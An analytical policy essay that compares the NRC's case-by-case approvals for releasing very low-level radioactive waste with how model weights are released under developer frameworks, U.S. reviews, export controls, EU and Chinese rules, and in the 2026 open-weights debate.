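The model's defenders point to two large, continuing studies of radiation workers. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), results from both support a linear relationship between cumulative dose and some cancers, even at low doses. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told the magazine that the NRC's proposal overlooked key studies supporting the model. A 2020 analysis that the NRC cites concluded that if a safe threshold exists, it is no higher than 1 rem.

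After its review, the NRC found no alternative to the linear model with enough scientific support to use in regulation. The worker studies make a threshold of several rem hard to defend, but they do not show what happens at 0.07 rem, the dose from a lifetime at 1 mrem a year. At that dose the linear model remains an assumption, and the BEIR V committee warned that it could be wrong in either direction. If a threshold exists above 0.07 rem, the lifetime dose carries no added risk. If the true risk is ten times the estimate, it is 3.5 in 10,000, the risk the Commission was prepared to accept in 1990 for practices that gave people 10 mrem a year.

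### The 2026 proposal and the release of materials

On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed dropping the "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA) principle, arguing that it can add cost and complexity "without a measurable safety benefit" (NRC 2026). Licensees would instead follow a "graded approach", taking stricter precautions as doses approached the existing limits.

The NRC's rule was still a proposal on 27 August, when Brumfiel (2026) reported on it in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. The public could comment until 31 August, and a final rule would take effect 30 days after publication. The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, had already stopped using ALARA, according to McDermott.

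The general limits would stay, but licensees could ask the NRC to approve a public limit above 100 mrem for a particular case, and the present maximum of 500 mrem would no longer apply. For many facilities, the level that triggers action on radioactive air emissions would rise from 10 to 25 mrem a year. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, noted that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses as a result.

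The NRC illustrated the effect of the change in air emissions using the same risk factor as in 1990, 5 in 10,000 per rem. The lifetime risk to someone exposed at the full level would rise from 3.5 to 8.7 in 10,000. The agency expects the whole proposal to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which Bahadori called "quite small" compared with annual operating costs.

The proposal would also delete the words "ALARA and" from 10 CFR 20.2002, the rule on landfill disposals, so an applicant would have to show only that doses stay within the NRC's limits. The few-millirem test would then lose its basis in the regulation.

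The NRC did not propose another figure for these disposals. For public doses in general, it plans to issue guidance that would free licensees from analysing ways to reduce a projected dose below 25 mrem a year. Staff could apply that level to landfill waste and approve doses several times higher than they usually do now, or they could keep the few-millirem test as a matter of practice.

The limit for unrestricted use of land at closed nuclear sites would stay at 25 mrem a year. Licensees would still have to show that further cleanup was not justified, but the term ALARA would no longer be used in the rule for this requirement.

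## Why did the United States never adopt a general release threshold?

The United States has no general release threshold because every attempt to write one failed, though not always for the same reason. Congress revoked the first in 1992, the NRC's commissioners shelved the second in 2005, and the agency withdrew a narrower proposal in 2020. The calculated risk was small each time. Much of the dispute was about who had the right to decide and whether the rule was worth writing.

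### A request from Congress

A 1980 law made each state responsible for the low-level radioactive waste produced within its borders. In 1985 Congress amended the law, set deadlines for the states, and told the NRC to create a way to exempt waste that did not need a licensed site. The instruction, still in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, gave the NRC six months to set up procedures for petitions to exempt "specific radioactive waste streams" (particular types of waste) with radioactivity low enough to be "below regulatory concern" (BRC). The NRC had to act quickly to exempt any waste stream that did not need regulation to protect the public.

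The NRC issued its first BRC policy in August 1986. The policy set out what a company's petition should contain and used a limit much like the one in today's landfill cases, a few millirem a year. The waste also had to have negligible potential for recycling. That December the NRC took the first step towards a general rule for such waste, but it never finished one.

The second policy, issued in July 1990, went much further. It set the criteria of 1 and 10 mrem a year and applied them to consumer products, recycled equipment, and the land and buildings of closed nuclear sites, as well as to waste.

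The reaction to the policy was hostile. *Below Regulatory Concern* (Geer 1991), a law-review note, reported that Maine, Minnesota, Vermont, Iowa and Pennsylvania had passed laws against putting such waste in landfills. Public Citizen, a campaign group, joined 28 other groups and the state of Maine in suing the NRC, arguing that the agency had not let the public comment on a draft. In Congress, Representative Miller called the policy an "invitation for abuse by unscrupulous operators" who might slip more radioactive waste into landfills. Critics there also warned that landfill owners would have to check every load of rubbish for radiation.

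### The states' objection

The states had a strong argument about authority. Congress had made them responsible for low-level waste and, as Geer pointed out, liable for damages if they failed to take possession of it by a deadline. Under the 1990 policy, the NRC could take some waste out of that system and then stop a state from requiring a licensed site for it, even if the state wanted more protection than the NRC thought necessary.

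Two bills in the House of Representatives would have let states set stricter rules. The NRC (1990) opposed both in a September letter from Chairman Carr. A majority of the commissioners thought that state rules would not significantly benefit the public and would create an "undesirable patchwork", leaving people unsure whether they were safe and possibly obstructing interstate trade. States might also cancel exemptions that hospitals relied on, such as the one for the excreta of patients given radioactive drugs.

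Carr added that the bills were premature, because the policy did not exempt anything by itself. The NRC would need a new regulation for each waste stream, and states could take part in writing it and challenge the result in court.

Commissioner Curtiss supported a national policy but disagreed with his colleagues about overriding the states. He had not heard any health reason for doing so. The best argument he knew of was that using local landfills would spare truck drivers a long trip beside the waste, and he considered the evidence for it anecdotal. He found it incongruous to call a risk too low for the NRC's concern and then insist on telling a state how to handle it.

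Curtiss had the stronger argument. A state that sent exempt waste to a licensed site would make its hospitals and power companies pay more but would hardly endanger anyone. The majority's case for uniformity was therefore mostly about cost and convenience, which are weaker grounds than safety for overriding a state.

### Moratorium and repeal

In February 1991 the NRC announced that it would try to build a consensus on how to apply its 1990 policy to waste, and stopped acting on petitions in the meantime. In July it suspended the policy completely. According to the NRC (1993), the effort ended in December because the agency could not get all the affected interests to take part. The suspension then became indefinite.

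Congress revoked both policies in the Energy Policy Act of October 1992. The act also allowed states to regulate, on grounds of radiation risk, the disposal of low-level waste that the NRC later exempted. Curtiss had wanted the states to have this authority, but he had opposed repealing the national policy, arguing that it was the only framework that could bring some discipline to the NRC's past and future exemptions.

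The NRC could still grant exemptions after the repeal, because Congress left in place the 1985 instruction and the agency's general power to exempt material from licensing. When the NRC formally withdrew the policies in August 1993, it said it would keep deciding individual requests under its older criteria. Carr had told Congress in 1990 that this practice "does not ensure consistent evaluation and control of risks".

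### Trying again in 1999

In June 1999 the NRC published a paper on how it might control solid material leaving nuclear sites. The choices ranged from unrestricted release to sending everything to licensed waste sites. The NRC received more than 800 letters and emails, and the people who wrote them disagreed sharply. In August 2000 the Commission put off a decision and asked the National Academies for a study.

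The study, published in March 2002, gave support to both sides. It found that the existing approach protected public health and did not need an immediate overhaul, but that it was also incomplete and inconsistent. It recommended that the NRC consider a broad range of alternatives with wide public participation. A second request for comments in 2003 drew over 2,600 more letters and emails, according to the NRC's *Scoping Summary Report* (2004).

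Some commenters wanted a clear national standard. They complained that licensees and regulators repeated the same work for each release, and that some harmless material went to radioactive-waste sites because nobody could say for certain that it was clean enough to go elsewhere.

The companies that might receive the material mostly opposed releasing it. Scrap dealers and makers of steel and cement feared losing customers who did not want radioactivity in the products they bought. A steelmaker would gain little from a slightly larger supply of scrap and could lose a lot of business if buyers began to distrust its steel. Calculating that the dose is low does not remove this risk, because customers can refuse to buy a product even if it would never have harmed them.

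Citizens' groups objected to the exposure itself, not to the NRC's estimate of its risk. One of their comments put the risk from 1 mrem a year at one fatal cancer for every 28,600 people exposed, almost exactly the figure given by the NRC's own risk factor. They considered this risk unacceptable because it was involuntary, avoidable and brought no direct benefit to the people exposed. Unlike a patient deciding whether a medical scan is worth the radiation, a shopper can't refuse a radioactive frying pan unless a label identifies it. Steelworkers would also be exposed, without the monitoring that nuclear workers receive.

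The groups also argued that nobody could undo a release if scientists later found low doses to be more harmful than previously thought. Some wanted the NRC to find and recover all the material it had already released. Others cited claims that official estimates understated the risk by a factor of 100. Those claims were much more speculative, and the objection to involuntary exposure does not depend on them.

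### The 2005 draft and five votes against it

NRC staff tried to satisfy both sides with a draft rule in March 2005, which would have limited material under 1 mrem a year to landfills and a few listed uses. Tables would have converted the dose limit into a concentration for each radionuclide, so that licensees could measure their material and check it against the tables instead of modelling doses. Licensees would also have had to keep records. The NRC called this a balance between technical issues and the concerns of the people it had consulted. Environmental groups still opposed the rule because they saw it as a revival of the BRC policy, according to WISE International's *US NRC rejects waste deregulation now*.

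All five commissioners voted against publishing the draft. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2005), the secretary's record of the Commission's formal decision of 1 June 2005, gives their reasons. The NRC had more urgent work, its case-by-case reviews fully protected the public, and reactors were closing later than it had expected. Commissioner McGaffigan noted that almost half of the country's reactors had already renewed their licences or applied to do so. Most of the rubble the rule was meant for would therefore not exist for years. He wanted staff to work on security rules instead.

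The individual votes, in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2005), show that the compromise itself was also unpopular:

- Commissioner Lyons thought it too strict. Material under 1 mrem was safe for any use, he argued, and limiting it to a few uses would suggest otherwise.
- McGaffigan also preferred unrestricted release at 1 mrem.
- Commissioner Jaczko thought the draft gave little or no assurance that the material would stay in its permitted uses. But he also criticized the existing practice as "neither transparent nor health and safety-based".
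- Chairman Diaz praised the draft and asked staff to resubmit it at the end of 2007.
- Commissioner Merrifield considered 1 mrem the right standard scientifically, but added that "this is not just a simple matter of science".

McGaffigan also wrote that sleeping next to someone gives a dose of about 2 mrem a year, so anyone worried about 1 mrem a year should avoid double beds. The comparison shows how small 1 mrem is, but it does not answer the citizens' groups, because sleeping next to someone is generally a choice.

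McGaffigan denied that pressure from interest groups had influenced his vote, and nothing in the record gives reason to doubt him. But public opposition probably mattered indirectly. It encouraged staff to add restrictions, which made commissioners who wanted a simpler rule less willing to support the draft. It also increased the work needed to finish the rule. McGaffigan estimated that the NRC could complete several security rules with the resources needed to issue this one and respond to comments.

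The Commission discontinued the work in 2016, according to *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Historical Perspectives of Very Low-Level Radioactive Waste*, a 2018 conference paper by NRC staff.

### Scrap metal and written limits at the Energy Department

The Energy Department (DOE) has written clearance levels for its own nuclear sites into departmental orders and standards, not an act of Congress. Other countries apply the international standard of 1 mrem a year differently. The NRC noted in 2005 that some European countries allow unrestricted use, while others release certain material only under conditions.

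Under its rules, the department can clear tools, equipment and scrap for any use if nobody will receive more than 1 mrem a year above background. A 2023 standard provides the limits for each radionuclide, which DOE's *Recommended Approaches for Rescinded Guidance* (2025) reproduces. For a mixture, the site divides the concentration of each radionuclide by its limit and adds up the results:

concentration₁ ÷ limit₁ + concentration₂ ÷ limit₂ + … ≤ 1

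The water that Vermont Yankee sent to an Idaho landfill shows how this differs from the NRC's approach. If DOE's limits had applied to the solidified waste, at the concentrations the NRC assumed, the main radionuclides would have given these results:

| Radionuclide | Concentration (pCi/g) | DOE limit (pCi/g) | Concentration ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tritium | 1,870 | 3,000 | 0.62 |
| Cobalt-60 | 6.9 | 3 | 2.30 |
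| Caesium-137 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Zinc-65 | 1.95 | 3 | 0.65 |
| Technetium-99 | 3.89 | 30 | 0.13 |
| Total | | | 4.70 |

The total is nearly five times what the rule allows, so the waste would not have met it. The NRC could approve the waste because staff knew where it was going and who would be most exposed. A table of limits for unrestricted release must cover any later use, so it is quick to apply but stricter than many cases need. DOE therefore lets its sites apply for different limits when the standard ones are unsuitable, so it still reviews some cases individually.

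The Department of Energy (DOE) had rules for clearance, but in January 2000 the Energy Secretary stopped the release of metal with radioactivity spread through it, and in July suspended the recycling of scrap from any radiological area. The department's reviews had found no evidence that earlier releases might harm the public. It acted because the public and industry were worried, according to DOE's *Revision to Clearance Policy Associated with Recycle of Scrap Metals* (2011). Recycling Today's *Energy Dept Considers Recycling Metal from Nuclear Sites* describes fears that the metal would end up in zippers, toys and dental braces. The steel industry also complained that people would think American steel was contaminated, and that the extra scrap could flood the market.

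The suspension was meant to be temporary. The department announced an environmental impact statement in 2001 but cancelled it in 2011. It then planned a shorter assessment, which it also cancelled, according to DOE's *Recycle of Scrap Metals Originating from Radiological Areas*. Meanwhile, many sites stored their scrap in buildings or outdoor yards to avoid paying for disposal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright rescinded both the moratorium and the suspension in May 2025, about 25 years after they began.

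### The 2020 proposal

By 2020 the wave of reactor closures that the commissioners had expected was under way. EnergySolutions, a waste company, was dismantling two nuclear plants, San Onofre in California and Fort Calhoun in Nebraska. It expected them to produce 18.4 million cubic feet of low-level waste and estimated that about 60 percent of it was "potentially clean". That share, roughly 11 million cubic feet, is more than a hundred times the volume of soil and debris in the 2012 request from the Humboldt Bay plant. The company argued that burying the potentially clean material at a licensed site would waste scarce space.

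In March 2020, the NRC proposed reinterpreting an existing rule to let exempted landfills take very low-level waste without approval of each disposal. The next month, EnergySolutions applied for a state permit to build such a landfill in Utah. It cited the proposal's upper limit of 25 mrem a year, several times the "few millirem" that the NRC usually allows. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the Committee to Bridge the Gap and two chapters of Physicians for Social Responsibility filed a joint objection with the NRC (NRDC, 2020). Hirsch submitted the company's application as an exhibit to that objection (*Comment on FR Doc # 2020-04506*, 2020).

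The NRC received about 200 individual comments and 15,000 form letters, most of them opposed. Many said the existing case-by-case process was good enough. Others wanted the NRC to define very low-level waste in a formal rule instead of reinterpreting an old one, and asked who would check that landfills followed the terms of their exemptions.

Opposition from state regulators probably did more damage. The NRC has handed much of its authority over radioactive materials to Agreement States, which would have had to approve and supervise many of the landfills. Ten of these states and the board of the organization that represents them did not support the change. Most said that restrictions in their own states would prevent them from applying it.

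The NRC withdrew the proposal in December. Its notice, *Transfer of Very Low-Level Waste To Exempt Persons for Disposal* (2020), explained that the main benefit would have been fewer approvals, and that this did not justify the cost because few companies would use the new route and the states did not support it. PEER, an organization of public employees that helped lead the opposition, blamed the failure partly on NRC staff, who it said had not worked out the proposal's practical effects.

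The NRC's 2026 proposal on low-level waste does not revive the idea of a general release threshold. Its concentration thresholds apply to the most radioactive low-level waste, according to Nuclear News. A September timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

### Case by case, or by rule?

Carr was right that a general rule would be more consistent. Two licensees with the same concrete would get the same answer, and both could plan for it years ahead. A rule would also give the public a better chance to take part, at least once, because anyone could comment on the draft and challenge the final version in court. The NRC can approve a reactor owner's landfill request by letter, without offering a hearing, so the opponents who defeated the general rules helped to preserve a process in which they have less say over each decision.

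Individual review lets the NRC learn more about each case. Staff can ask where the waste is going and who will drive it there, and can require another sample if there are too few data. Individual review also limits the effect of a mistake. Staff twice missed a spreadsheet error at Humboldt Bay, but it affected waste going from one plant to one landfill, while a similar error in a national table would have affected every licensee that used the table.

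The NRC receives only a handful of requests a year and can examine each one, so the commissioners in 2005 had little reason to spend years on a rule that would replace so little work. The case for a rule gets stronger as more reactors close and requests increase. But it must also address an objection some commenters raised in 1999 and 2003, that individual reviews do not count the combined effect of many releases. A general rule would have the same problem unless it also limited the total.

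Case-by-case review probably survived because it needs much less agreement. For the Vermont water, the NRC needed a landfill operator that wanted the business and two states that did not object. A general rule would have required steelmakers to accept scrap that might frighten their customers, and people across the country to accept a dose they had not chosen. The NRC could show them that the calculated risk was small, but that was not enough to get their consent.

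## Who decides today whether model weights are released?

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release model weights. No federal law in the United States requires a company to get permission before it publishes them, whereas a nuclear plant must get the NRC's approval to send rubble to a landfill. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and report the results, but it does not approve individual releases. China has proposed export controls that might cover some releases.

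### Developers' own rules

Many leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish such a framework, but each company still writes its own rules. Most of these rules use capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds.

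The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" in biology, for example, if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. For a hosted model, these can include monitoring users and closing accounts. Neither works on a downloaded copy, so OpenAI would find it very hard to meet this requirement if it published the weights of a "High" model. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

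Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, addressed release more directly. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had listed, and Meta could not reduce that risk, the company would keep the model within a small research team. Meta measured this help against what people could already do with existing tools, which is a form of marginal risk. Neither company put a number on "significant" or "meaningful". Two careful reviewers could therefore read the same test results and disagree about whether the help was meaningful, whereas NRC staff can redo a licensee's dose calculation and get within 10 percent of the licensee's answer.

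OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the overall risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. The NRC's dose test has no similar clause that would loosen it if another country released more highly radioactive material.

### How OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss

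In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests, because the company could not take the weights back once they were published.

OpenAI described the decision in the model card, a document published alongside the weights. Its staff had asked three questions about the larger model:

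- Did it reach "High" in any of the three tracked categories as built?
- Could an attacker fine-tune it to reach "High" in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
- Would publishing it significantly advance what people could do in biology with open-weight models?

To answer the second question, OpenAI trained the model, as an attacker might, to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks. To answer the third, it ran its biology tests on other developers' open-weight models. It answered no to all three questions. Its rule therefore set an absolute limit, that the model should stay below "High" even after hostile fine-tuning, and a marginal one, that the model should add little to what anyone could already download.

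The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests and agreed that the model had not reached "High". OpenAI also asked for comments on its method from METR and SecureBio, two organizations that evaluate AI risks, and from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who had become a critic of the company. These reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

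Of the release decisions described here, this one by OpenAI is closest to an NRC approval. OpenAI published its criterion in advance, tested a bad case as well as the expected one, and explained its reasoning. Its bad-case test, fine-tuning the model for harm, corresponds to the NRC's calculation for someone who drills a well into buried waste.

The outside experts reviewed the method but did not decide on the release. NRC staff checked the doses for the Vermont Yankee water, and two states saw the draft before the approval. For gpt-oss, one company built the model, tested it, judged the tests and approved the release. The public received the evaluation together with the weights, too late for objections to change the decision.

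### The American review framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires officials to develop a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance for publishing models.

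The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The order also sets no consequence for a bad result. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks.

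The White House showed the resulting framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though Axios' sources said it did not clearly define those capabilities or risks. While the government reviews a model, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on access even for employees.

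The White House AI vetting framework exempts open-weight models. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed this to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*), and Axios reported a clause stating that nothing in the framework restricts open models once their developers have released them. The exemption might not last, because officials told companies at a meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

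The White House framework provides for examining models that stay on their developers' servers but exempts those that anyone can copy. By the NRC's reasoning this exemption is backwards, because the NRC is more cautious about unrestricted release than about waste going to a known place.

The practical reasons for this are that open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones, and that many of the strongest came from Chinese companies that a voluntary American programme could not reach. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to models from Moonshot and Alibaba. These reasons apply less well to American open-weight models, which the government could ask to test. They also concern a whole category of models, whereas the NRC exempts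 a particular waste stream after someone has calculated the dose from it.

People who otherwise disagree about regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

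By September, a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to submit new models to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements in 2024, according to The Decoder. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements did not provide for the public to see the results.

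On 29 September the heads of several large AI companies also signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Under the accord, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own release rules, but the reported terms include no common rule for release.

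### Export controls on two hosted models

Besides the voluntary framework, the government has used export controls, which limit what companies may send to foreign countries and foreign nationals. In 2026 the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to an advanced model because of its cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service recorded. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic was expected to reactivate Mythos 5, which specializes in cybersecurity, and Fable 5 after the Commerce Department gave permission.

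Suspending a hosted model was an unusual use of export controls, which normally apply to goods, software or technical information that leaves the country. A foreign customer of a hosted model receives only the model's answers. American export rules also generally exclude software and technical information already published for anyone to use. If that exclusion covers model weights, the rules would give the government little power over a model that anyone can download.

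The government did not publicly clarify what standard it had used. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had written to the administration to ask what standards it uses to judge a model a national security risk, what legal authority it has for the export-control orders, which agencies decide and what recourse companies have. She probably would not have needed to ask if the Commerce Department had published a criterion for imposing the controls or a finding that explained why they ended. An NRC safety evaluation covers most of these points in its first few pages.

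The case does show that a government can suspend a hosted model and later restore it, but also that this may achieve little when comparable models are available elsewhere. On 16 July, about two weeks after the report that the controls would end, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. Within a day it had overtaken Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for building web interfaces, according to The Wire China (2026). Building web interfaces is a different skill from hacking, so Kimi K3 did not necessarily have the ability that had worried the government, but no American official had a say in whether its weights became public.

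### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has binding rules for developers, including safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models (CGTN, 2026). A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and information on how to use it, under a free and open-source licence, does not have to prepare some of the required technical documentation. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

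This relief ends when a model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties are the same for open and closed models.

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is public and fairly easy to check. It measures the computation used to train a model, not the harm the model can do to people, so it is closer to a limit on the weight of waste than to a radiation dose limit in millirem. Crossing it brings further duties but does not bar publication.

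A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers the release decision itself. Companies that sign it must define the level of risk they will accept and must not put a model on the market if its risk exceeds that level. They report their assessment to the Commission's AI Office and generally have to involve independent evaluators. However, the companies set the acceptable level themselves, and they need to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. The code also uses marginal risk in one provision, which exempts a company from protecting a model's weights from theft to the code's standard if a more capable model is already available to download.

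Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw a model from the market. For an open-weight model, a withdrawal order could remove the official download page but not the copies people already have.

### China

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so Beijing's rules affect what the rest of the world can download. In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi also called for "security and controllability" in the speech, and concluded that China had not yet decided how to balance the two. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The Center for a New American Security,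 a Washington research organization, wrote that the options included barring public release (CNAS, 2026).

On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreign customers' use of a model through a website, app or API. Open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, and the controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain. The ministry took comments until 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement.

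The draft lists technologies by type. It would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A general-purpose model can often write malicious code and find vulnerabilities to some extent, so much would depend on how officials decided whether a model contained a listed technology.

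China and the United States take almost opposite approaches to what they control. The American government restricted two hosted models and exempted open ones from review, while the Chinese draft exempts hosted access and would control some transfers of the technology itself. China's approach makes more sense because only hosted access can be withdrawn later. Yet both governments treat a model as no longer their concern once it is published. Under the Chinese draft, a model that was already public would escape the controls however dangerous it was, which might reward developers for publishing before the rules become final.

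CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a commentary from October 2026, said the draft may signal a shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models, and discussed what this could mean for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to run AI without depending on another. A hospital in Brazil that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, but cannot count on getting the next version. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, went further, predicting that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The simplified licensing for open source suggests the opposite, and which reading was right would depend on how the ministry applied its final rules.

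### The argument over openness

In July 2026, after reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, many technology companies signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They compared open weights with the open-source software of the 1980s, which now supports most of the internet. They argued that open weights increase competition, lower costs and let customers keep control of their data without depending on a single provider. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that the developer loses control after release, but they argued that broad access helps defenders more than attackers and makes safeguards easier to develop.

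Other supporters focus on what restrictions would not achieve. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argued that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that rules penalizing them would give other countries the lead in open models. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily.

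R Street asks a good question about marginal risk. If five other models can already find the same software flaws, withholding the sixth protects few people. This argument for release is much weaker for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous ability, because no free substitute exists yet.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter that month. He opposed banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop misuse, because people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He was more afraid that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, which it could do without publishing them. But he thought open-weight models could carry more risk than closed ones, because developers can't easily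 monitor or withdraw them.

Amodei wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any "sufficiently capable" model, open or closed. Alignment risks arise when a model acts against its developers' or users' intentions. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. This is a *de minimis* rule of a sort, although he did not specify the threshold.

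The signatories and Amodei disagree most about who gains when everyone has a powerful model. Amodei thought the attacker might gain more in biology, because a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted testing, rather than either side's assumptions, to settle such questions. Testing can show whether a model can explain how to alter a virus, but it is less able to show whether defenders would respond in time, because that depends on laboratories, factories and governments as much as on the model.

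Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia, which published a copy of the letter, sells the chips that run open models. This does not make either argument wrong, but it is a reason to want someone else to judge the evidence.

A third group would defer release until a developer has met stated conditions. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that the degree of openness should depend on "rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety". The signatories of the industry letter treat openness as valuable unless someone shows a particular danger. This proposal would instead put the burden of proof on developers, who would keep an advanced model's weights private until they had shown that publishing them was safe enough. The NRC also puts the burden on the applicant, but it requires proof only that the dose will be small. Demonstrating safety in general would be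 much harder.

### Compared with a landfill approval

The table compares three of these arrangements with the NRC's approval of landfill disposals.

| Arrangement | Public criterion | Published evaluation | Reviewer outside the developer or licensee |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC landfill approval | "A few millirem" a year | Yes, a safety evaluation report | NRC staff, who can refuse |
| OpenAI's release of gpt-oss | Below "High" after hostile fine-tuning, with little added to existing open models | Yes, together with the weights | Experts who advised on the method |
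| US review framework | No, the cyber threshold is classified | Not required | Federal officials, but open-weight models are exempt |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Public threshold for extra duties; signatories set their own limit on risk | At most a summary | The AI Office, which does not approve releases |

No arrangement for AI has all three features. OpenAI's process had a public criterion and a published evaluation, but no outsider could refuse. The American framework has outside reviewers, but its standard is not public. In the export-control case, a government department could refuse, and did for a time, but officials had not explained what would change their minds.

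A government reviewer may also not be neutral. Under Executive Order 14409, the same officials are responsible for promoting American AI and checking its dangers. The Atomic Energy Commission likewise both promoted and supervised the nuclear power industry until 1974, when Congress abolished it, largely because of that conflict, and gave supervision to the new NRC. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of advanced models under civilian control, told Nolan that this oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

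An independent agency would still need a standard to judge a model against. The NRC's reviewers could disagree with PG&E about a spreadsheet because both were calculating the same quantity, in the same unit, for a test they both knew. A reviewer would have much less to check if the standard were "meaningful help to a novice".

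## Can a model's risk be estimated as a dose can?

Nobody can yet estimate the harm from publishing an AI model as reliably as the NRC estimates the dose from a truckload of waste. Developers can measure how a model performs on tests of dangerous abilities. To estimate harm from those scores, they would also need to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how much it will improve their chances and what will happen if they succeed. Developers can do without these estimates only for models so weak that an attacker would gain nothing from them.

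### Two chains of inference

Both estimates start with something people can measure and end with harm that is difficult or impossible to observe. The table lists the steps from measurement to harm.

| Radioactive waste | How people know it | AI model | How people know it |
|---|---|---|---|
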